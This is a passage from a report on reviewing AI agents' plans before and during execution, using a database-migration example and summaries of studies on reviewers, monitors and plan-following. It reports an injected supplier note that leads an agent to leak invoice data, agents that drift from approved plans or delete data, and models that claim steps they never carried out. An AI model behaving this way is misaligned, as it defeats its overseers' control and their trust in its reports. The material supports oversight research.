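The original five-line plan fails at stage 1, because it has no preconditions, no branches and no definite checks. A reviewer who continued anyway could still suspect several hazards:

| Line | What the reviewer can suspect | What the reviewer has to ask the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up the database. | A later line destroys the backup. | Where will you store it? |
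| 2. Copy it to B. | Orders arrive during the copying. | Will the shop be closed? |
| 3. Check everything looks right. | The check misses lost orders. | What will you compare? |
| 4. Switch the application over. | The application stays connected to A. | How will you redirect it? |
| 5. Clean up A. | The agent erases the disks. | What will you delete? |

The suspicions all come from the reviewer's knowledge of databases. A head of billing reading the same five lines might have none of them. The reviewer also can't confirm or rule out any of them from the plan alone, so he or she has to question the agent and review its answers.

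### Reviewing the formatted plan

The formatted plan has the nine steps with their preconditions, checks and branches, the two hold points, and the added step that restarts the order application after step 5. Besides the two hazards in step 4, a reviewer could find the following:

| Where | Question | Hazard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: close the shop | Precondition false? | The agent starts at 2:15 a.m., after the permitted time, and has no instruction for a late start. | Postpone the move to the following Sunday. |
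| Step 1: close the shop | Left out? | The shop is still open, but on a quiet night A may receive no order for five minutes anyway, so step 2 begins. | Check that an ordinary account can't place an order. |
| Step 2: write a backup to vol-C1 | Wrong object? | vol-C1 contains another team's files, which the backup overwrites. | Require an empty volume. |
| Restart the application | Too early? | The change to orders-db hasn't reached the application's machine, so the application reconnects to A. | Restart it only after a lookup there returns B's address. |
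| Hold 2 | No branch? | The head of billing refuses consent, and the agent has no instruction for a refusal. | Leave A running and end the task. |
| Steps 4 to 7 | Sequence | The shop is still closed after 3:00 a.m., when it should have reopened. | End Hold 1 no later than 2:50 a.m. |
| Steps 6 and 8 | Sequence | The test order is still on B when billing prepares its next invoices. | Mark the order so that billing ignores it. |
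| Steps 7 to 9 | Sequence | New orders exist only on B, and no step sets up a nightly backup there. | Set up and test that backup before step 7. |

To find the late reopening, a reviewer has to add up times from different parts of the plan, because each limit looks reasonable alone. The copy may run until 2:40 a.m. If the switch and the test order then take 5 minutes, and the administrator takes the full 20 minutes allowed to respond at Hold 1, the shop could still be closed at 3:05.

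The reviewer can find such combinations more quickly by following one thing through the plan, such as the clock, the test order, or an order that a customer places on Monday, and asking after each step where it is and what could happen to it. Following Monday's order, for example, reveals that it exists in only one place. Comparing every step with every other step is slower because the number of pairs grows quickly. Twelve steps make 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, and 200 steps make 19,900.

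Comparing the two versions isn't a fair test of the format, because the formatted plan also contains far more facts. The format itself lets the reviewer ask the same six questions of every step. The example also can't show how many of these hazards a reviewer would find in practice.

#### A program that neither plan mentions

Suppose the staff who take telephone orders use an old program that connects to A by its numerical address, not through the name orders-db. Nobody uses the program at night, so it doesn't affect the order counts or Hold 1. On Monday morning, web orders go to B, but telephone orders still go to A. The warehouse now works from B, so it never sees the telephone orders.

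Neither version of the plan mentions this program. In the formatted plan, the precondition for step 7 covers only the order application's connections to A. Hold 2 would reveal the problem, because the program would be on the list that the head of billing receives. But by then a week of telephone orders could be missing from B.

Stage 2 offers a better chance. The planner assumed that only the order application writes orders to A, and a reviewer who notices this can ask for a list of every program that has connected to A in the past month. Questions about the written steps won't reliably lead a reviewer to ask for that list, because the assumption isn't written anywhere.

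The reviewer can also limit the damage without knowing about the program. One condition for the whole move was that only one database accepts new orders at a time. After step 7, B accepts orders, but no step stops A from accepting them too. If the agent makes the database on A read-only before the shop reopens, the telephone staff will still have a problem on Monday, but an error message on their first order will alert them to it.

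### How long the review takes

With the restart and the two holds, the formatted plan has twelve entries. If each question takes a minute, the questions about individual steps take:

12 × 6 = 72 minutes

This is longer than the hour for which the shop closes. A shorter review could ask all six questions only about the three steps with possible irreversible effects. These are steps 2 and 4, which could overwrite data, and step 7, after which customers place new orders on B. For the other nine entries, the reviewer would ask only what happens if the precondition is false and what happens if the agent leaves the step out:

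(3 × 6) + (9 × 2) = 36 minutes

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a system that similarly saves effort when checking an agent's individual actions. A language model turns a company's policy into yes-or-no questions in advance. JevAct then checks only selected actions, because only some mistakes are hard to undo.

In the database example, the shorter review would still find five of the seven hazards that the six questions revealed. It would miss the early restart, which could waste the night, and the missing instruction at Hold 2, but neither would lose an order. The review is harder than the example suggests, because the reviewer has to recognise the irreversible steps before asking the questions. A reviewer could overlook, for instance, that writing a backup might destroy other data on the volume.

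A 200-step plan would take 200 × 6 = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours, to review. If a quarter of its steps were irreversible, the shorter review would still take 10 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates that one model has a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person that long. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

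A task that takes a person 16 hours would have 192 steps if each step took five minutes. Asking six questions about every step, at a minute per question, would take more than 19 hours, so the person could finish sooner by doing the task without the agent. The same is true of any plan whose steps take a person less than six minutes on average. For long plans, a company therefore has to ask the questions about fewer steps, reuse procedures that someone has already reviewed, or have an AI system do part of the review.

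### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer's findings depend partly on its instructions. In *PreFlect* (2026), a model reviews an agent's plan before execution and flags at most two errors, choosing those that would make the task fail. This limit keeps the feedback short. But overwriting another team's files on vol-C1 wouldn't make the database move fail, so a reviewer with these instructions could reasonably ignore the overwriting.

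*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) has models check each of their own steps for six types of error, including faulty logic, incorrect tool use and invented information. None of the six directly covers the harm a step could do, so a company that wants a hazard review has to ask for one explicitly.

#### VerifyLLM

In *VerifyLLM*, Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025) tested a system that corrects household robots' plans before execution. The system first translates the task into a formula that specifies what has to happen and in what order. A language model then examines each action along with the actions around it, and keeps it, moves it, removes it or adds a missing step before it.

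With Claude as the reviewer, VerifyLLM had these effects on plans from a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, measured against a reference plan for each task:

| Average errors per plan | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Order errors | 16.48 | 9.47 |
| Extra actions | 9.14 | 8.32 |
| Missing actions | 10.28 | 10.17 |

The reviewer hardly reduced the number of missing actions, although omissions caused several of the hazards in the database plan. The drop in order errors may also overstate the improvement. Grigorev and colleagues compare the two plans position by position and count any surplus actions at the end as order errors. A plan can't have more order errors than it has actions, so deleting actions can lower the count even if the rest stay in the wrong order.

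The system did best when the model saw up to five actions on either side of the one it was checking, with an F1 score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, of 0.65 out of 1. With seven actions on either side, the score fell to 0.54. In the version of the database plan that stored the backup on vol-A1 and later deleted that volume, the two steps were eight entries apart. A reviewer that saw only five entries either way would not see one step while checking the other. It would see both only while checking a step roughly midway between them.

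These results come from testing very small planning models on short household tasks and comparing each plan with a single reference, although a task may have several good plans. A stronger reviewer might do much better. When Llama 3.2 1B reviewed the plans, order errors fell only to 15.12 and missing actions rose to 11.18.

VerifyLLM also edits the plan instead of just reporting its faults. A list of faults would be safer for a plan with irreversible steps, since any step the reviewing model adds or moves needs its own review.

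#### Making the model answer every question

An AI reviewer can also skip questions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that prevents this when drafting hazard analyses of engineered systems. Software creates a blank for every combination of a control action and one of four types of failure. The model has to fill each blank with a specific unsafe action or a reason why that type doesn't apply. For the database plan, asking six questions about each of the twelve entries would produce 72 blanks.

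The software guarantees that an entry exists, but not that the answer is good. In one test, a model's responses for eight entries were cut off, and the software recorded them as "not applicable". Tetteh and colleagues designed the software to keep a record of such cases, but someone who read only the finished table could mistake a technical fault for a judgement that the entry did not apply.

The models also differed widely in how many unsafe actions they listed. On three systems, including a car's automatic emergency braking, GPT-4o listed an average of 45 per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. A person who spent a minute on each would need 45 minutes for the shorter list and about three hours for the longer one. The longer list isn't necessarily better, since these counts don't show how many of the hazards were real.

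#### A judge that never sees the planner's reasons

*Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot planner called RuleGraph. It divides an instruction into smaller tasks, rejects the harmful ones and plans towards a goal based on the rest. The planner writes a separate plan for each relevant safety rule, and a judge checks each plan against its rule. RuleGraph then combines the plans in stages, and the judge checks each combined plan against all the rules it has to meet.

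The planner has to explain how its plan avoids each harm, but the judge never receives this explanation. Taheri and colleagues want the verdict to depend on what the plan does, so that a persuasive justification can't make up for an unsafe step.

The test of RuleGraph used 97 instructions, most of which combined legitimate tasks with a harmful one. In one example, the robot was told to put away an oven mitt and leave the oven running with its door open. A plan counted as correct only if it completed all the legitimate tasks and none of the harmful ones.

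| System | Plan contained the harm | Correctly handled |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, revised after a judge's feedback | 14.4% | 18.6% |
| RoboGuard | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph with all rules checked together | 2.1% | 67.0% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 83.5% |

RuleGraph also completed all 40 harmless instructions, so it wasn't avoiding harm by refusing everything. However, no failures in 97 attempts is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. The harmful tasks were also deliberate attacks, whereas most hazards in the database plan are accidental omissions by the planner.

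The fourth row gives some support for asking separate questions about a plan instead of asking once whether it is safe. When RuleGraph handled all the rules together, it got 16 fewer instructions right. But it also wrote one plan instead of several, so the difference may come from the planning as much as from the judging. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden explanation.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues that a reviewing model may miss a subtly wrong edit, and that a person can't audit every action of a fast agent. It argues instead for fixed checks that block any action they can't verify, even though they will sometimes block a valid one. Such checks suit single commands, where software can test whether each option exists, but they wouldn't reveal that new orders on B have no nightly backup.

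Hiding the planner's reasons is still easy to try with human reviewers. The plan can keep a separate column for the purpose of each step if the company hides that column until the reviewer has answered the six questions. If the reviewer has already written that the backup could overwrite files on vol-C1, and the planner wrote only that the volume "provides safe storage", the reviewer will know that the planner hasn't answered the objection.

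## What human reviewers catch and miss

A reviewer who asks six questions about each step still has to recognise a hazard in the answers. Several research teams have measured how well people judge AI systems' plans, actions and code. Most tested a single aid, such as an editor for the plan or a question that people must answer before accepting the plan.

### Editing an agent's plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and booking flights. The agent wrote a numbered plan for each task, then carried it out in a simulation. Of four groups of about 60 people, one could edit the plan before the agent began, one could correct each action as it came up, one could do both, and one could do neither.

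Three of the six plans had faults. The clearest was in the currency task, which called for two transactions. The plan put both into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it dropped one. The tutorial had explained this limit, and the editor had a button for splitting a step.

None of the participants who had to use this plan unedited got the right result. Among those who could edit it, only 10% to 13% did, even though they had learned about the limit. This gives some support to the rule of one action per step, because breaking it ruined the task. A program could have flagged the double step more reliably than the participants did.

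Editing also made sound plans worse. In the study by He et al., which scored every plan from 1 to 5, the three sound plans fell from 5 to averages between 4.3 and 4.8. In the alarm task, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not correct the actions. It may therefore be safer for a reviewer to return a plan with comments than to rewrite it.

Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. In the groups that couldn't edit, 79% to 97% trusted the faulty plans. Some of this trust was reasonable, since the agent often succeeded despite a fault. It completed the credit card task correctly 78% of the time when it worked alone from an imperfect plan. But 80% to 89% of the participants who couldn't edit trusted the currency plan, which always failed when unedited.

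People who could edit the plans were less confident in them, but no better at telling sound plans from faulty ones. He et al. suggest that the plans' clear, logical structure made them seem plausible. If so, writing plans as procedures could make the problem worse by adding structure. The experiment had no loosely written plans for comparison, so it can't show whether structure has this effect.

### Questions before acceptance

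Another approach is to make people answer a question about a plan before they can accept it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such questions with 214 people, who reviewed AI plans for five writing tasks along with the resulting drafts. Three of the plans had a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant extra steps. None had its steps in the wrong order, so the study can't show whether people notice when a step comes too early.

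One group only clicked "Proceed". A second group chose a step and identified an assumption behind it, usually from a list. A third picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A fourth did both tasks.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who answered the what-if question accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group that just clicked "Proceed". Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination didn't significantly reduce the number of faulty plans they accepted. A company therefore can't rely on reviewers' opinions to choose a review method.

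A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the simple comparison. People who looked for assumptions had about half the odds of giving accurate feedback, compared with the "Proceed" group. The effect of the planted faults also reversed, so people appeared more accurate on faulty plans than on sound ones. The analysis may have coded right and wrong answers the wrong way round. If so, looking for assumptions helped more than the simple comparison suggests. Ghosh and colleagues don't resolve the contradiction, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of both looking for assumptions and planting faults.

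The six review questions described earlier resemble the what-if question, so its poor result is a reason for caution. But participants asked it about only one step and had no separate questions about preconditions, objects or checks. The assumptions group also had more help, because an AI model wrote their list of possible assumptions. For the database plan, a similar list might have included "Only the order application writes orders to A", which would have pointed the reviewer towards the telephone-order program.

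Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 other people as they worked. Only four read the plan first, five concentrated on the draft, and three used the plan mainly for reference. These habits may not apply to someone approving a database move, who has no finished result to look at.

### The same facts in two layouts

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of format. They studied requests that look harmless alone but cause harm because of earlier steps. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals from some invoices. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file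 contains.

Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each made 12 decisions about such requests, for a total of 960. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps. Each participant used one of four interfaces:

- **Conventional prompt:** a short description of the action.
- **Exact prompt:** the details that the agent would pass to the tool, such as the file and the recipient.
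- **Log:** the exact details, the user's original restriction, and every earlier event in order of time.
- **Ledger:** the same facts as the log, with the restriction at the top, the relevant events highlighted, and a statement of the combined consequence just above the decision buttons.

In the invoice example, the ledger records that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the approved auditor. The ledger doesn't mark this as a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction.

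| | Conventional | Exact | Log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Confidence error (Brier score) | 0.210 | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.143 |

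The Brier score measures how far people's stated confidence was from their actual results, so lower is better. People using the ledger were somewhat better at knowing when they were right.

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the conventional prompt to the ledger. Nearly three quarters of that drop came between the conventional prompt and the log, which gave participants more facts. A company that shows its reviewers one-line requests would probably gain most by adding the missing information, even in a plain list.

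#### How much the arrangement helped

Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 with the ledger. After adjusting for the type and length of task and for differences between participants, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may not have helped.

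The experiment was too small to settle the question. If the true rates matched the observed ones, researchers would need about 455 unsafe requests per interface to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With six unsafe requests per person, that means 76 people per interface instead of 20, and the actual number would be higher because one person's decisions tend to be alike.

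The time saving is a little clearer. People decided about 5 seconds faster with the ledger than with the log (interval 0.1 to 11 seconds). They reported about the same workload with the ledger and the log, and much more with either than with the conventional prompt.

Participants also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with the ledger than with the log, 103 of 120 compared with 105. This difference could easily be chance, but it would matter if unsafe requests were rare. Suppose only 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people kept approving at the rates in the table. People using the ledger would stop about one more unsafe request than people using the log, but they would also refuse about 17 more legitimate ones. That would be worthwhile if the unsafe request would erase customers' orders, but not if it would send a meeting invitation to the wrong colleague.

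The comparison also tests more than layout. The log and the ledger contain the same facts, but the ledger also connects them, which is part of the reasoning a reviewer would otherwise have to do. A plan in procedure format may still leave that to the reviewer, for example by listing "vol-A1" in step 1 and again in step 5.5 without pointing out the match. An equivalent of the ledger would add to step 5.5: "vol-A1 contains the backup from step 1. This step deletes vol-A1." Software that tracks the system's state through a plan could generate such statements if its descriptions of the tools are accurate.

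#### Where the ledger failed

Participants using the ledger still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, including 7 of the 40 in which the violation, such as a prohibited recipient, was visible in the request itself.

The ledger's advantage was largest in absolute terms in 12-step tasks, where participants approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. But when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed to explain such a chain. With only 30 decisions per interface, the result could also be due to chance. If an agent writes a backup to a folder, moves the folder to vol-A1 and later deletes vol-A1, it would be sensible to put each of these steps on its own line.

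Hossain and colleagues assumed that all the consequence statements in the experiment were correct. In a separate test without participants, the software behind the ledger detected 107 of 120 violations, reported six as unknown because it lacked evidence, and missed seven. A reviewer might trust a reassuring statement about one of those seven. The researchers say a further study should test whether people catch wrong or incomplete statements.

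### Business users and separate steps

The head of billing has to release Hold 2 but may know little about databases. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, studied people in a similar position, marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience in programming or data science. They showed these participants an AI system's analyses of a television company's sales. Participants saw plain-language descriptions of the methods and results, but not the code. Virk and Liu had checked that the descriptions matched the code.

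In the first survey, ten people judged eight analyses. Each analysis carried a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best reviewers received a $6 bonus on top of $8 in base pay. Even so, participants found none of the flaws consistently, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad business decisions.

The reviewers were better at finding explicit errors than omissions. When the AI chose variables for predicting sales, nobody named the useful ones it had left out. Most also failed to notice that its explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored seasonal effects, which people in marketing should know about. Several hazards in the database plan are also omissions, such as the missing nightly backup on B. A form with fixed fields can reveal that a precondition was left blank, but not that the planner never thought of a step.

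Virk and Liu then surveyed 18 people using descriptions split into numbered steps. This format substantially helped people notice only one flaw, in which the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but had tested only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed it in the version with numbered steps, compared with five of ten who had read paragraphs in the first survey. With so few people, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in seven even if the layout made no difference.

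Some of the descriptions also gave two alternatives for each of the AI's decisions. Only four of nine people given these alternatives found the flaw in the pricing task, but on four other tasks, people given the alternatives found the most flaws. The extra material may have made some people think harder and distracted others. One marketing manager wanted less explanation of method and more summary points and visuals. The head of billing might similarly find a list of the programs that will lose access to A more useful than the full plan.

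### Finding faults with a checker's report

A checking program can find some faults for the reviewer. Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong*, built one for ComfyUI, a program for creating images by connecting components in a graph. ComfyUI checks that the connections have matching labels, but the components can still be incompatible. In one example, a workflow finishes without an error but produces an image with corrupted colours.

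The checker, ComfyTy, looks for incompatible components before the workflow runs. In a study with ten participants, its reports raised the share of faults that people located correctly from 35.0% to 87.5%, and the share for which they chose a valid repair from 30.0% to 62.5%. The gain in locating faults is larger than any from a layout change in the other experiments, although ten people is a very small sample. Even with the reports, people chose a valid repair less often than they found the fault, which is another reason to review a corrected plan again.

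The checker can't report every fault. On workflows rebuilt from users' problem reports, it detected 67% of 108 failures. It raised no false alarms on 765 working workflows. Suppose reviewers located 87.5% of the faults it reported and 35% of those it missed. They would then locate about 70% overall:

0.67 × 0.875 + 0.33 × 0.35 ≈ 0.70

The result would be lower if reviewers took a clean report as proof that the workflow was sound.

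### Gaps in the experiments

None of these five experiments tested the full procedure format. Virk and Liu compared separate steps with paragraphs, and Hossain and colleagues compared two arrangements of past events. Neither team compared reviewers' results for a hazardous plan with preconditions, hold points, checks and branches to results for a prose version containing the same facts.

Most participants also had little at stake. Hossain and colleagues used unpaid volunteers, while the studies of plan editing, acceptance questions and business users recruited paid participants through the website Prolific. A database administrator knows the servers, can look up doubtful facts and may have to explain any lost orders to the company. An administrator could therefore review plans better than these participants did, but may also have many other jobs to do that day.

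The sessions were also short, about 20 minutes in Hossain and colleagues' study and about an hour in Ghosh and colleagues' study. Sessions this short can't show how someone reviews a plan after months of approving similar ones.

### More approvals with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) is a study of people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code on GitHub. An agent submits its proposed change as a pull request, and a person can approve it, request changes or just comment. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months by 400 people, who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests.

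| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and 20% didn't change.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good experiences that the agents' code deserved more trust. They may have been overloaded and approved requests after long delays. Or they may have become habituated, inspecting the code less closely after approving many similar requests.

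Approval of human programmers' pull requests fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' requests in the same projects rose. This is some evidence against a general change in reviewers' standards. The agents' changes also didn't get smaller, which is some evidence against the work having become easier. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, although the two are hard to separate because both increase with every review.

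Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, partly because comments fell most among reviewers whose approval rates rose. But better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, because reviewers would find fewer faults. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time spent waiting for a reviewer, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

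The study did not measure the quality of the code. All the agents received updates during 2025, and if their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it. The study shows that approval rises with experience, but not that reviewers miss more faults.

A company could measure this directly by occasionally giving its reviewers a plan with a known hazard and blocking its execution. If experienced reviewers caught fewer of these hazards than they used to, that would be evidence of habituation. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else inspect some of the requests in a long run of approvals, neither of which requires a new format.

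### Approval requests that conceal their effects

Attentive reviewers can also miss harm when the request doesn't reveal it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents mishandling files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused any known harm.

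Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent approval prompts lead users to approve everything blindly or to switch the prompts off, which some users call "YOLO mode". The reports can't show how common this is, because someone who stops a harmful action in time has little reason to report it.

In the incidents and attacks where the user's awareness was known, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed it later, and 8% remained unaware. The 83% figure is probably too high for agents in general, since people can't report harm they never notice. Even users who noticed immediately were often too late. Among cases whose reports showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved a loss that nobody could fully recover.

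An accurately worded request can still leave out its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, a command that builds a program. If the project includes a malicious component, the command can also read the user's private login key and change the command-line settings, but the approval prompt shows only the build command. In a real case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory instead, because "~" also stands for that directory and the agent didn't mark it as an ordinary file name. A plan with the step "Delete the file named ~" would have met the rules for a clear action, and a careful reviewer might well have approved it.

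Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS to let people review the effects of an agent's commands as well as the commands themselves. It holds the agent's file changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. The changes in the other three looked consistent with the task, so the agents left them for the user to judge. YoloFS gives the user a second chance to catch a deletion, but it can't take back a password that the agent has already leaked.

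## Whether the agent carries out the plan that was approved

In an earlier version of the database plan, a reviewer struck out a step that would have deleted disk volume vol-A1, which held the backup. That correction doesn't protect the backup if the agent runs short of disk space at 2:20 a.m. and deletes vol-A1 anyway.

Suppose 10 of 100 plans contain a serious hazard, and reviewers get 6 of them corrected. If agents disregard a third of those corrections while they work, review removes 4 hazards instead of 6. Agents may also introduce hazards that weren't in the plan, which reviewers couldn't have caught by reading it.

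### How closely agents keep to their own plans

In most agent systems, nothing forces the agent to follow its plan. The language model chooses one action at a time based on everything it has read so far, and the plan is only part of that. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a plan's influence may fade as the model reads more error messages and file contents.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models plan and carry out tasks on websites, in software projects and in a simulated household. They counted a run as faithful if every recognisable step took place in the planned order, even if the agent did other things in between. Between 12% and 68% of runs were faithful, depending on the model and type of task.

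Agents kept the planned order less often when plans were longer. They kept it in 33% to 92% of runs when the plan had fewer than four steps, 0% to 52% when it had eight to ten (the range that includes the nine-step database plan), and 0% to 33% when it had more than ten, although some of the groups with long plans were small. Some of the departures were probably harmless, since the order of two steps doesn't always matter.

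Oota and colleagues also built executors that impose the plan's structure on the model. Success rates rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repairs. The larger gain may not come only from following plans, because the best executor for household tasks carried out several candidate plans separately and kept the best result. An agent can't do that when it is moving a company's only orders database.

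Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 runs in which coding agents tried to fix software faults. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, fix it and test the fix. Agents fixed fewer faults without this plan. Reminding them of it every five steps made them depart from it less and improved results, so a reminder is a simple first measure. But a poor plan led to worse results than no plan, and adding sensible phases could lower success if they didn't match how the model usually works.

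Their compliance score is the cube root of three numbers multiplied together: the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, the share in the right order, and a figure that falls when the agent does things outside the plan. Applied to the nine-step database plan, the score shows why a high average isn't enough for a reviewer. If the agent skips only the trial restore, it scores:

(8/9 × 8/9 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.92

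If it carries out all nine steps in order and then deletes server A's disks, it scores:

(1 × 1 × 9/10)^(1/3) ≈ 0.97

The second run destroys data and still gets the higher score. A company needs to know which departures occurred, not only how many.

### Agents given written procedures

Early tests found that agents often failed to follow procedures that people had written. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the benchmark SOPBench, tested customer-service agents on 663 tasks in areas such as banking and healthcare. An agent passed only if it made the required checks in a permitted order, respected every constraint and left the database in the right state. GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49%. Agents did worse when users tried to talk them into ignoring a rule.

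A separate benchmark with a similar name, SOP-Bench by Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025), has more than 1,800 tasks based on industrial procedures. Two common types of agent completed 27% and 48% of the tasks on average. Nandi and colleagues deliberately added redundant detail to some procedures and unnecessary tools to some tasks, so some of the failures may be partly due to how the procedures were written. When an agent had many more tools than it needed, it called a wrong one nearly every time.

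Newer models appear to break such rules less often. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) examined recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models. Their sample included 417 unsafe runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 14 by GPT-5. The comparison is rough because these are counts, not rates.

#### Aircraft emergencies

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on emergency procedures for two light aircraft. Each model acted as the monitoring pilot in a simulated cockpit, where it could read instruments and set controls. To succeed, it had to reach every required final state without breaking a safety rule on the way. A violation still counted if the model later corrected the dangerous setting.

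The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of runs, and the weakest in 12.3%. In two-thirds of failed runs, the model achieved the critical goals, such as restarting the engine, but left other required items undone. Each model tried each task three times, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded all three times on only 53.4% of the tasks. For ten of the 12 models, more than half of the omitted steps were ones the same model completed in another attempt at the same task. One successful rehearsal of a database move is therefore weak evidence that the agent will complete every step during the real move.

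Some models also misreported their work. In one type of failure, the model listed a step and then skipped it, or claimed to have completed a step it never carried out. This is another reason to rely on the servers' logs instead of the agent's account.

The models did not have the text of the emergency procedures, so the test measures their recall of the procedures as well as how reliably they acted. An agent that has the approved plan might omit fewer steps.

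#### Events the procedure doesn't cover

In *DIAGFLOWBENCH*, Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues (2026) gave models the full procedure. They turned 50 factory troubleshooting flowcharts into 1,676 conversations in which a model advises a machine operator. In half of the conversations, the operator sometimes reports something the flowchart doesn't cover. The model should then say so, ask for more information or refer the operator to someone else.

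When an operator said something the flowchart didn't cover, the ten models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, rarely invented a step. Much more often, in 15.7% to 67.4% of these cases, they chose a real step from the flowchart that didn't apply, which Gil de Avalle and colleagues call forced mapping. It was most common when the operator's words resembled the text of the procedure. After a mistake, models named the right step for the operator's next message, which the flowchart did cover, only 1.0% to 9.1% of the time, compared with 70% to 85% in ordinary conversations.

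Something similar could happen in the database move. Suppose the payment company's list includes charges for orders that are missing from both A and B. The plan has a branch for an incomplete copy, so the agent deletes the database on B and copies it again, which can't recover orders that A never recorded. A program that checked only whether the action appears in the plan would allow it. To block it, the program would have to check the branch's condition, which is that B lacks orders that A has.

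### What happens as rules multiply

Xiao and colleagues compared ways of making an agent obey a growing number of rules. Their system, ContrAgent, uses contracts. A contract states what the agent may assume about its surroundings and what it must guarantee in return. For example, the database plan requires that the shop stay closed until the administrator releases Hold 1. In the logic that ContrAgent uses, this is:

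(¬reopen U release) ∨ G ¬reopen

Here ¬ means "not", U means "until", ∨ means "or" and G means "always". The formula means that either the agent doesn't reopen the shop until the release, or it never reopens it. Software converts the formula into a small checker that follows the agent's actions and blocks any reopening before the release. The checker doesn't use a language model.

The experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench tasks in seven areas of customer service. In the table, the first figure in each cell is success, the percentage of permitted tasks the agent completed. The second is safety, the percentage of forbidden tasks it was prevented from completing.

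| Constraints per task | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–9 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 93 / 79 | 82 / 44 | 84 / 29 | 90 / 10 | 100 / 0 |
| Rules in the prompt | 87 / 100 | 62 / 98 | 73 / 83 | 48 / 90 | 18 / 84 |
| Second model as guard | 68 / 100 | 26 / 98 | 12 / 100 | 12 / 100 | 6 / 96 |
| Contracts | 78 / 100 | 77 / 100 | 86 / 100 | 83 / 92 | 100 / 100 |

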